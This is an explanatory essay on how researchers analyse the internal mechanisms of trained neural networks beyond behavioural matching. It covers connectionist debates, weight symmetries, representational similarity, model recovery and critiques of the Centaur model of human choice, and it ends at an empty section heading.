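# Analysing what a trained neural network does, beyond showing that it reproduces behaviour

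## Reproducing behaviour and explaining it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. Its designers write a training procedure rather than rules for the task, and this procedure uses examples to adjust the connections until the outputs are correct. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet the trained network consists of millions of numbers that no person chose. Researchers study trained networks to work out what those numbers do, because people can often get a network to give the right answers without knowing how it produces them.

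For example, Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* describes a network that reads English words aloud by turning spelling into sound, a descendant of a 1987 system called NETtalk. Each word moves through a window thirteen letters wide, and at each step the network uses the surrounding letters to work out how the middle one is pronounced. A letter can produce one sound, like the "t" in "hot", two sounds, like the "x" in "box", or none, like the "e" in "cake". After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, the network pronounced them all correctly, including irregular words such as "give" and "pint". It also scored 98.8 per cent on 166 invented words it had not been trained on, and its simulated response times correlated well with those of people naming printed words.

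The network performs the task, in some respects the way people do, but so far it has not explained much about reading. Explanation also matters in practice. Bullinaria points out that some countries forbid lenders to refuse credit without a reason, and a neural network's output does not count as one.

### Units, weights and training

Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, works through a network small enough to follow by hand. It has five units. Two input units, A and B, hold the numbers that the network receives. An output unit, E, gives the answer. Between them sit two hidden units, C and D, "hidden" only in the sense that they are neither input nor output; anyone running the program can read their values. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it, and the activity of a hidden unit is the sum of what reaches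 it:

C = 0.5A + 0.3B

D = 0.4A + 0.2B

The output unit E receives 1.5C + 0.8D, where C and D are the hidden activities. E is 1 if this total exceeds a threshold of 1, and 0 otherwise. When A is 1 and B is 0, C is 0.5 and D is 0.4, so the total is 1.07 and E is 1. When A is 0 and B is 1, C is 0.3 and D is 0.2, so the total is 0.61 and E is 0.

The first input produces the hidden-unit activities (0.5, 0.4). This pattern is the network's representation of that input, and it is also a point on a plane with one axis for each hidden unit. Bullinaria's reading network has 300 hidden units, so each letter in its context becomes a point in a 300-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, but we can still find which points lie close together and which directions separate them.

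Green chose the five-unit network's weights by hand, but a training procedure normally starts from random weights. It presents an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this many times over the whole set of examples. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating these changes, passes the error back from the output towards the input. Bullinaria's network has 338 input units, 76 output units and roughly 124,000 weights to adjust. A researcher could print out every weight and have a complete description of the network, but still understand little more about how it works.

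### Three levels of explanation

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses. The implementational level covers the physical machinery, whether silicon or nerve tissue. These levels help identify what is missing when we show only that a network reproduces behaviour.

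Green's small network is simple enough to explain at the upper two levels. Trying all four combinations of 0 and 1 shows what it computes: E equals A, whatever the value of B. The procedure is less obvious, but substituting the hidden activities into the output shows that the network compares 1.07A + 0.61B with 1. B adds to this total but never changes the output. A second network could have zero weights on everything coming from B and give the same four answers. The two networks would then match in behaviour, meaning that their outputs agree on a set of inputs, but differ in mechanism, meaning the internal parts and causal relations that produce the outputs.

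Psychologists disagreed about how people get from print to speech. Many held that there are two routes, a store of individual words for oddities like "yacht" and a set of rules for invented words like "slint". Others used networks to argue that a single process could handle both. Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, separates the network architecture, which the modeller chooses, from the functional architecture, which emerges in training and may be very hard to find. David Plaut and James McClelland built a network with only one visible route, but they still had to inspect it after training to see whether it had divided the work between two. They found no hidden units reserved for exception words. Coltheart did not think this settled the matter, because the network had only 100 hidden units and its vocabulary had about 700 exception words. The choice of 100 was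 arbitrary, and a larger network might have given a different result.

Researchers also disagree about which level networks belong to. *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (Goldsmith, 1998) places connectionist explanations at the algorithmic level. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that networks at best describe the machinery that runs a mind made of symbols and rules. If they were right, even a perfect analysis of a reading network would be about the wrong level for psychology. The network's outputs cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same ones.

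### The dispute of 1990 to 1993

Connectionism, the attempt to explain mental abilities with neural networks, revived in the mid-1980s and had produced plenty of working models by the end of the decade. In *What connectionist models learn* (1990), Hanson and Burr argued that these models were valuable mainly because researchers could use them to study systematically how learning and representation affect each other, rather than because they resembled the brain or lacked explicit rules. They supported this argument by analysing several large networks, including NETtalk and PARSNIP. PARSNIP had learned to recognise sequences of grammatical categories using 45 hidden units between 270 inputs and 270 outputs.

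The article appeared with commentaries, among them Pavel's *Learning from learned networks* (1990), whose title describes the whole programme. In *Problems of extension, representation, and computational irreducibility* (1990), the philosopher Patrick Suppes found the statistics on NETtalk and PARSNIP interesting but thought they fell short of an understanding of how the networks work. He also found the notion of representation too vague. In mathematics, a claim that one structure represents another comes with a statement of exactly which relations carry over, and nobody had supplied that for networks.

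McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, drew the harsher conclusion that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, although it may help someone develop a theory. The main example was a model of word reading that Mark Seidenberg and McClelland published in 1989. Fantuzzi (1992) sets out the argument in *Connectionism*. The model performed as human readers do. But a theory of reading should specify which regularities and exceptions of English spelling the system has encoded, how it represents them, and how it applies the right knowledge at the right moment, so that "a" gets one sound in "hat", another in "hate" and the first again in "have". Seidenberg and McClelland could not specify these things. Apart from the program itself, they could offer only general remarks that representations are distributed over many units and that similar words have similar representations.

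McCloskey suggested treating a network as biologists treat an animal model. A laboratory rat is an object of study rather than a theory, but it is easier to experiment on than a person, and what one learns from it may lead to a theory of people. Green later objected that a shared physiology and evolutionary history justify drawing conclusions about humans from rats, whereas nothing comparable connects humans to networks. Green added that running a network is not even an experiment, since the outcome follows from the program as a theorem follows from axioms. The first objection is serious for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about human readers, but it doesn't apply to studying the network for its own sake. On the second, a theorem can be unknown even when everyone knows the axioms, which is roughly the situation with a trained network's mechanism.

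In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), Seidenberg answered with Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory organises the data from a set of experiments and predicts similar data. An explanatory theory derives the phenomena from a few concepts that have independent support and were not invented for the task. Seidenberg granted that researchers can use a network merely to implement an existing theory or as a statistical tool for complex data. But he argued that connectionism could also supply general principles that, combined with facts about a particular domain such as English spelling, would yield explanations. According to Goldsmith, the resulting claims for the reading model included the absence of an explicit mental dictionary, a single process for regular words, exceptions and invented words, and a new link between the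 effects of a word's frequency and those of its spelling consistency.

Yap and Shirai (1994), in *On the Nature of Connectionist Conceptualizations and Connectionist Explanations*, report Seidenberg's shorter reply to McCloskey's specific questions. He argued that the model's theoretical claims concerned the form in which the system holds knowledge, not the coding of particular letters, which anyone interested could study by looking at the hidden-unit activity that different spellings produced. Yap and Shirai themselves pointed to Jeffrey Elman's sentence-prediction network, where a cluster analysis of hidden activity had separated nouns from verbs.

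This reply concedes more to McCloskey than it refutes. If the answers come from examining the hidden units, then the network's match with human readers did not provide them, and someone still has to examine the units. The claim about a single process also has to be checked inside the network, as Plaut and McClelland's search for a second route in their own network showed. Seidenberg makes a stronger point about what to look for. A full catalogue of how one network codes each "a" would answer McCloskey's questions but might still be only descriptive.

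### Which details matter

Green had pressed the complaint further in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998). In an ordinary theory, every postulated entity accounts for something. Mendel could not see genes, but each gene accounted for a trait. If a network of 326 units predicted some behaviour correctly, that would not show that 326 units govern the behaviour in people, since 325 or 350 would probably have done as well, and there is no particular reason why the model contains unit 123. Green imagines a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict the outcomes of political uprisings from economic and social data. Even if the network predicts very well, the historian learns almost nothing about revolutions unless its internal activity can be interpreted. The only alternative Green saw was to build networks strictly from known properties of neurons and offer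 them as literal models of the brain.

Goldsmith replied that Green had looked for the theory in the wrong place, since theories come from scientists rather than models. The terms of a connectionist theory are abstract properties of how networks behave, rather than units and connections, though which properties deserve that role is still an open question. Goldsmith's best example is a 1993 study by Plaut and Tim Shallice. An earlier network, when damaged, had reproduced a puzzling pattern in deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse words that look alike and also words with related meanings. Plaut and Shallice varied the definition of the task, the number and arrangement of the units, the training procedure and the way of scoring the damaged network. The error pattern changed surprisingly little. In all the versions, the patterns of activity for familiar word meanings had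 become stable attractors, states towards which the network's activity settles from nearby states.

Green was right that most details of a network are optional, and Plaut and Shallice built a method on this by varying those details and checking which results stayed the same. An analysis is network-independent when its result does not depend on the arbitrary details of one trained network. This can mean three different things.

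**Independence from labels and coordinates.** Exchanging C and D in Green's five-unit network, along with all their weights, leaves every output the same but changes the representation of the first input to (0.4, 0.5). The statement that the first hidden unit is the more active one is now false, so it was never a fact about the mechanism. The distance between the representations of the two inputs is still about 0.28. But doubling the weights into C and halving the weight out of it increases that distance to about 0.45, again without changing the outputs. An analyst therefore has to say which changes count as arbitrary before claiming that a description is unaffected by them.

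Backpropagation cannot start from equal weights, so modellers start from random ones. Coltheart observes that where a task has several solutions, the starting weights may decide which one the network reaches. Comparing several networks trained from different starting weights can show how much of their structure came about this way, which studying a single network cannot. The attractors of Plaut and Shallice are an early finding of this kind. If a feature recurs across the networks, that is evidence only that it does not depend on what was varied, so a feature found in ten networks with the same number of hidden units may still be due to that number.

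**Derivation from the task, the data or the training process.** Suppes suspected that many features of a trained network are accidents, and compared wanting to explain them all to attaching importance to the exact order of heads and tails from a fair coin. One can have a theory of the process that produces the sequence, and Suppes proposed that researchers likewise seek a probabilistic theory of the procedures that produce networks, not of the individual networks. Bullinaria gives a small, informal argument about how training shapes the reading network. Weight changes that serve a regular spelling pattern recur from word to word and add up, while those that serve exceptions tend to cancel, so training should favour the most regular mapping that fits the data. One can reach that conclusion without examining any particular network.

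A result can be network-independent in one of these ways and not in the others. A description free of labels may still describe an accident of one training run. A structure may turn up in every network without anyone knowing why. A theory of training, like the theory of the coin, may predict only how often each outcome occurs, not which one a given network has reached. Suppes also took seriously the gloomier possibility that very large networks are computationally irreducible. In that case, no account shorter than the network itself would describe its workings accurately, and the only way to learn what it does would be to run it. The dyslexia study is modest evidence against this, at least for networks of the size it examined, since a single property accounted for a pattern of errors that many different sets of weights had produced.

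## Why the same outputs can come from different mechanisms

Bullinaria's network behaves much like a human reader, but this does not prove that it reads as people do. Even if a network that worked as people do would give the same answers as people, a network that worked in some other way might give them too. Concluding that the network works as people do because it answers as they do is the mistake logicians call affirming the consequent.

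In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) looked for the mistake in research that uses networks to model the brain. They rewrote published claims in formal logic and found some that seemed to rely on the reversed premise that if a model correlates with human data, then it does what humans do. That premise makes the argument valid, but hardly anyone would defend it once it was written down. Guest and Martin argue that the way researchers treat failures shows they don't really hold it themselves. An adversarial image, for example, contains changes too small for people to notice that can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Anyone who believed that matching people on ordinary photographs guaranteed human-like vision would have to conclude that the network had never really matched them. Researchers tend instead to propose changing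 the network's training or design.

A mismatch between a network's answers and people's answers is more informative than a match. If a network that works as people do would give human answers, then one that gives different answers does not work as people do. Matching answers don't settle whether the network works as people do, because a different mechanism could also produce them.

Different mechanisms can perform the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so we learn nothing about the second by finding that the first needs winding. Sometimes we can generalise from one case. One sample of a chemical element is enough to establish the melting point of every sample, but only because we already know that they all have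 the same composition. Waxes differ in composition, so we can't reliably predict one piece's melting point from another's. We can't assume that networks and brains are alike inside, because that is what we are trying to find out.

### Three networks that add

Neural networks can differ inside as the clocks do. Rescaling the weights around a hidden unit in Green's network, for example, changed the distance between two representations but none of the outputs. A network that adds two numbers shows how misleading such a change can be. It has inputs x1 and x2, hidden units h1 and h2, and an output y:

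h1 = x1

h2 = x2

y = h1 + h2

Now multiply the weight into the first hidden unit by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10:

h1 = 10x1

h2 = x2

y = 0.1h1 + h2

The output is still x1 + x2 for every input, so no behavioural test could tell the two networks apart, but their hidden activity differs. In the original network, the input (1, 1) produces the pattern (1, 1), halfway between the patterns for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two patterns, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The pattern for (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two. In the stretched network, (1, 1) produces (10, 1), which has a similarity of 0.995 with the pattern for (1, 0) and only 0.10 with the pattern for (0, 1). A researcher might conclude that the stretched network hardly distinguishes (1, 1) from (1, 0), although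 x1 and x2 contribute equally to the output.

The general rule is short. Put the weights into the hidden layer in a matrix W1 and the weights out of it in a matrix W2, so that the network computes y = W2W1x. Choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W1 with QW1, and replace W2 with W2Q⁻¹. Then

(W2Q⁻¹)(QW1) = W2W1

and every output stays the same. In the example, Q was diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A change to the weights that leaves every output the same is a symmetry of the network. If Q is a rotation, all the patterns turn together and their similarities survive. If Q stretches some directions more than others, they generally don't. Since there are infinitely many choices of Q, the outputs cannot identify the representation, meaning that they do not single out one candidate.

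One might object that the stretched network works in the same way as the original, just on a different scale. That is a reasonable description of it, but other solutions differ in more than scale. Consider a third network:

h1 = 0.59(x1 + x2)

h2 = 0.59(x1 + x2)

y = 0.84h1 + 0.84h2

The third network also outputs x1 + x2, up to rounding, but it does the addition in the hidden layer, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical patterns. Switching off the first hidden unit changes the output to x2 in the original network and to half the correct sum in the third network.

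### Which solutions fix the similarities

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the complete set of solutions for two-layer linear networks, the family that includes all three adding networks. A solution is any pair of weight matrices that minimises the mean squared error on the training data. They divided these solutions into four classes by what else the weights minimise. "Size" in the table means the sum of the squared entries.

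| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarities between hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W2W1 | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of W2 | The training data fix them |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W1 plus size of W2 | The training data fix them |

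The classes overlap, and every solution belongs to the general linear class. The least-squares condition stops input directions that never occurred in training from affecting the output. It restricts only the product W2W1, so many different pairs of W1 and W2 satisfy it, and the hidden patterns can take almost any arrangement. Braun and colleagues trained a network to link items to their places in a hierarchy, and found weights that solved this task while the hidden patterns for the items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

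The two minimum-norm conditions remove this freedom by penalising stretched representations. In the original adding network the squared weights sum to 4, and in the stretched one they sum to 102. The third network's sum is 2.83, the lowest possible, so it is a minimum weight-norm solution. Other networks reach the same total, but their hidden patterns are rotations or reflections of the third network's, so the similarities are identical. In the hierarchy task, minimum representation-norm solutions gave more similar patterns to items that were closer together in the hierarchy. In minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities also reflected the arbitrary code for the inputs. Each class therefore has its own fixed set of similarities, and two networks that compute the same function can still have different similarities if they come from different classes.

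The need to generalise does not push a trained network into either of the last two classes, because its error on new data depends only on the overall map W2W1, in which Q cancels out. Noise in the inputs does not either, because it passes through the same map. Braun and colleagues proved that the least-squares solutions are exactly the ones that minimise the expected error under input noise, and these solutions allow almost any similarities.

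Noise in the weights has a different effect because it enters between Q and Q⁻¹. The hidden activity multiplies any error in an output weight, and the output weights multiply any error in the hidden layer. If every weight in the adding networks is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected squared error for the input (1, 1) is about 0.06 in the original and third networks but 1.03 in the stretched one. Braun and colleagues proved that, when the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected error is lowest for minimum representation-norm solutions and for no others.

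If evolution or training favours systems that tolerate faulty weights, systems with the same function should end up with the same representational similarities. Braun and colleagues suggest this as one reason brains and artificial networks often have similar representations. They add that a preference for such systems is a bias that has to be justified in each case. Their proofs show which solutions exist, but not which one a given training procedure will reach.

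In simulations, Braun and colleagues compared networks by using linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The prediction's accuracy depended mainly on which classes the two solutions belonged to, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. It could therefore be high even when the networks computed different functions.

### Networks with nonlinear units

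Practical networks are rarely linear. Many use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. With ReLUs, most choices of Q would change the network's outputs, but the one in the example does not. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by 10 multiplies its activity by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. A researcher can also copy a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, without changing the outputs.

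Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images, displayed as a picture, showed two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. This procedure preserved only the labels. They also changed the weights using exact symmetries, which preserve every output, and this too could hide the similarities in hidden activity that had reflected the task.

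*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far such changes can go. Suppose we compare a ReLU network with a reference, such as recordings of brain activity, by correlating the two sets of similarities among the same inputs. Adding hidden units and rescaling them can bring the correlation as close as we like to 1 or −1 without changing any output. For ten ordinary images, 44 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough. The same limits apply whatever function the network computes, so a high correlation need not mean that the network does anything like what the brain does. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can leave only one possible set of similarities, and the paper gives conditions under which it does. Each feature then counts towards the similarities in proportion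 to its contribution to the output.

Ordinary training also produces a variety of solutions, though perhaps nothing as strange as these deliberate constructions. Much of the evidence comes from recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them so that they can hold information over time. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks from neuroscience to measure such differences systematically.

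Training may also miss mechanisms that would work. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained a series of networks and penalised each new one if earlier networks' activity could predict its own. The later networks still did the tasks, but without the fixed-point attractors that the usual solutions relied on, and some performed better under difficult conditions unlike those in training. Attractors had appeared in every version of Plaut and Shallice's dyslexia network. The tasks were different, so the 2025 result doesn't overturn theirs, but a structure may keep appearing because training favours it rather than because the task requires it.

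### When a match is still evidence

Affirming the consequent is a fault in a deductive argument, but scientists often reason from effects to probable causes. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. It requires several good explanations to choose from, and they doubt that the neuroscience of cognition has these yet.

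Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, are more optimistic. They take their standard from the philosopher Ronald Giere, who asked why X-ray photographs were such good evidence for James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA. The photographs would very probably show a particular pattern of spots if the model was right, and probably wouldn't if the real structure was very different. The invalid argument leaves out the second condition.

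The strength of a match as evidence for a shared mechanism is the probability of a match if the mechanisms are the same, divided by its probability if they are different. Suppose the same mechanism would certainly produce a match. If only one in a hundred rival mechanisms would also produce it, a match multiplies the odds in favour of the same mechanism by 100. If nine in ten rivals would, it multiplies them by about 1.1. For the original adding network and the stretched one, the ratio is exactly 1, however many sums we check.

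Cao and Yamins apply Giere's standard to networks trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The hidden activity of these networks predicts the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain, although their training used no brain data. Untrained networks, the wrong layers of the trained networks, and idealised models that were given the correct category all predicted the responses less well. This is better evidence than a match in outputs because it concerns internal activity and because rival models were tested and did worse. It still excludes only the rivals that somebody has tested. The comparison also fits a linear map from the network's units to the neurons. Such a map can absorb any invertible linear mixing of the units, so a good fit does not show that individual units correspond to individual neurons.

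### Whether harder tasks leave fewer mechanisms

Cao and Yamins also give a reason to expect few alternative mechanisms. Their contravariance principle states that the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can perform it. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. For example, many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into a thousand categories. Two systems that can both sort the photographs are therefore more likely to work in similar ways.

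Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, but they draw practical advice from it. Neuroscientists often simplify a task to understand it thoroughly. Cao and Yamins recommend studying demanding, realistic tasks instead, because a simplified task may have many solutions that look nothing like the brain's. They also recommend using networks only just large enough for the task. They present all this as a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution.

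The definition makes the solutions to the harder task a subset of the solutions to the easier one, but a subset of an infinite set can still be infinite. A linear network can absorb a Q whatever its task, so making the task harder never removes that freedom. The principle also assumes a fixed network size, but in practice people build larger networks for harder tasks. Theiss and colleagues argue that the range of possible mechanisms then need not shrink at all, so contravariance alone cannot explain why large networks often have similar representations.

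The later paper *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems. One covers networks that use ReLUs, or a smooth version of them, and have no redundant units. If two such networks agree at a late layer up to a linear map, the units in their earlier layers match one to one, apart from scale. There are exceptions, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. Another theorem allows some redundancy. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and any network of the same design must use at least 80 of them to do the task. If two networks agree up to a linear map at that layer and the next, at least 80 of the first network's units in that layer have a counterpart in the second.

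These theorems are compatible with the elephant examples. The theorems ignore scale, so the original and stretched adding networks, built with ReLUs, would count as perfectly matched even though their cosine similarities differ. Yamins and Nayebi accept that duplicate units can change similarity scores arbitrarily, and propose removing the redundant part of a representation before comparing it.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much spare capacity trained networks have. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They point out that language models predict text better as they get larger, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. But they have not measured how close real networks or brains come to having no redundancy, and they leave open whether training makes the rare exceptions more likely.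 They also report Huang and colleagues' finding that, in the recurrent networks, harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more alike but their weights more different.

### Behavioural evidence for symbols

Matching behaviour can stop being good evidence for a mechanism when new rival explanations appear. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 case against neural networks relied partly on the observation that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A mind that combines symbols by rules would have this ability automatically, while the neural networks of the time did not reliably show it. By Giere's standard, the ability was good evidence that the mind uses symbols, because a neural network, the main rival, would probably have lacked it.

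*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that two human abilities no longer support the view that human thought works by manipulating symbols, because neural networks now have them too. The first is combining familiar ideas in new ways. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, produce combinations they are unlikely to have met in training. About 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. The second is learning rules from a handful of examples, which networks can do with suitable training.

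Griffiths and colleagues do not conclude that the human mind works as a language model does. That would be affirming the consequent again, with networks in place of symbols. A network might produce these behaviours by implementing a symbolic system, in which case both descriptions would be true. Griffiths and colleagues still use symbols at Marr's computational level to describe the problem that people and networks solve. One reason is that networks acquire these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language and computer code. For the algorithmic level, they call for behavioural tasks that better distinguish between possible mechanisms and for direct study of how networks represent symbolic computations internally.

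## Behavioural tests that tell matching systems apart

Most rival mechanisms, unlike the original and stretched adding networks, agree on the inputs people happened to try but disagree on others. A good test therefore uses inputs on which they should disagree.

Researchers can check a test before relying on it by running it on a case where they already know the answer. In a model-recovery study, they generate data from one of the candidate models and see whether their usual analysis selects that model. If it often selects another, its result on human data is only weak evidence for the model it selects.

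### Recovering a known model

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran such a study on 20 vision networks with different architectures and training. They used about 4.5 million human judgements from the THINGS odd-one-out experiment, in which people saw photographs of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the one that didn't belong.

To get a judgement from a network, they recorded its activity for each photograph at a late layer. They then measured the similarity S of each pair by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The network's choice is the photograph left out of the most similar pair. For photographs a, b and c, the probability of choosing a is

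p(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

where T sets how random the choices are. Before calculating the similarities, Avitan and Golan multiplied the activity by a matrix W, which they fitted to the judgements. W can stretch, shrink and mix the units. For a layer of p units it contains p² adjustable numbers. Fitting a matrix like this is common practice, and the study asked what it does to the comparison between networks.

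The procedure had four steps:

1. Fit a W for each network to the human judgements, and set T so that the network's answers vary as much as people's do. People vary a lot here: the majority choice of the other participants predicts one person's answer only 67.8 per cent of the time.
2. Pick one network and draw simulated answers from its probabilities.
3. Fit all 20 networks to the simulated answers from scratch, including the network that produced them.
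4. Compare their predictions on photographs left out of the fitting. Recovery succeeds if the network that produced the answers predicts them best.

Avitan and Golan ran 600 of these contests at each of 18 training set sizes. Guessing would identify the right network 5 per cent of the time. The analysis identified it less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand trials, and less than half the time with 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment. Even with 4.2 million trials, it was right less than 80 per cent of the time.

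One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, was repeatedly misidentified as the source of answers that another network had produced. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second, on average, at predicting their own simulated answers. Larger networks have a larger W, which might have given them an unfair advantage, but reducing every network to 500 dimensions did not improve recovery. Adding ten more candidates lowered recovery to about 70 per cent. With this larger set, the analysis identified even the general type of training (with labels, without labels, or with images paired with text) only 73.7 per cent of the time.

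### What the fitted transformation hides

The adding networks show how W can cause such mistakes. Suppose the three items in an odd-one-out trial are the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In the original network, the similarity is 0 between the first two and 1 for each of the other pairs, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely to be the odd one out. In the stretched network, the similarity between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 100, so the odd one out is almost always (0, 1). Similarity judgements would therefore distinguish the two networks, although no list of sums could. But setting W to diag(0.1, 1) turns the stretched patterns back into the original ones, and the difference disappears.

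Avitan and Golan found something similar in the real networks. A network was harder to recover when fitting W to the human data had greatly changed its similarities, and also when its transformed activity varied along many dimensions.

They repeated the contests with no W, with one adjustable weight per unit, with a matrix that kept only ten dimensions, and with the full matrix. More flexibility made the networks better at predicting human judgements but harder to tell apart. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the limit set by human variability, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who cared only about predictive accuracy would therefore choose the full matrix, even though it makes the right network hardest to identify.

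Leaving out W altogether can also mislead. People might use the same features as a network but weight them differently, and a test without W would then reject a network that was largely right. The 80 per cent figure is specific to this task and these 20 networks, and recordings from neurons might give a different one. The simulations were also easier than a real experiment in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates, which is almost certainly not the case when testing people. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing stimuli on which the models should disagree, as well as collecting more trials.

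### Centaur

A prominent recent dispute about matching human behaviour concerns Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and trained a small set of additional weights on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then records what the participant saw, chose and won. Centaur predicts each choice from the text before it.

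The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. For people whose data were not used in training, Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when a treasure hunt involved magic carpets instead of the spaceships used in training, and when a game had three options instead of two.

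Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. When The New York Times (2025) asked whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, Marcel Binz said it did not yet do so "out of the box". Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argued that Centaur led away from such a theory, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* makes three objections. Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough to show that it reproduces the effects that matter to psychological theory. The model lacks the basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour. And even if it behaved like a person under such changes, it is unclear what that would teach us about the mind.

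In support of the second objection, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, as quoted in *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. Psych-101 includes experiments on memory for digits, but a language model has the whole transcript available when it answers, and learning to predict human choices did not remove that advantage.

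### Altered and masked transcripts

A model might also predict choices without using the task description, for example by exploiting people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested for this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, or removed everything except the past choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

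Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two when it was given only the past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. They also found that it did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

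The test that instructed Centaur to output J shows that the model does not reliably follow instructions, but it doesn't show which parts of the transcript the predictions depend on. The rest of the transcript still recorded people who had followed the real instructions and had often pressed other keys. A model trained to predict those people can be expected to rely on that record.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, investigated this by removing information in stages. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur, and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. In one condition they kept the layout of each transcript but replaced its contents with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". They measured how much of the models' predictive success remained:

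R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the score for guessing evenly among them. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

| What the transcript contained | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Layout and past choices, with the contents masked | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

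Removing the instructions therefore did little harm to the models' predictions, as Liu and Ding had found. Masking what people saw and won did far more. Some of that harm may have come from wording unlike anything in training, but the models were clearly not relying on past choices alone. Oh and Gobet also shuffled earlier trials. This made little difference in the odd-one-out task, where the trials are independent, but it mattered in a task where each offer of money depended on the previous answer.

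Oh and Gobet still deny that such models are theories, because they propose no mechanism. They suggest using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, which shows how much a real theory still has to account for. Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in a similar way. People in one experiment chose between two products using ratings from four experts. One proposed strategy was that they took the product with more positive ratings and broke ties by consulting the most reliable expert. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this strategy missed, in which people took a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new model fitted the data as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand.

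### Predicting a choice and producing one

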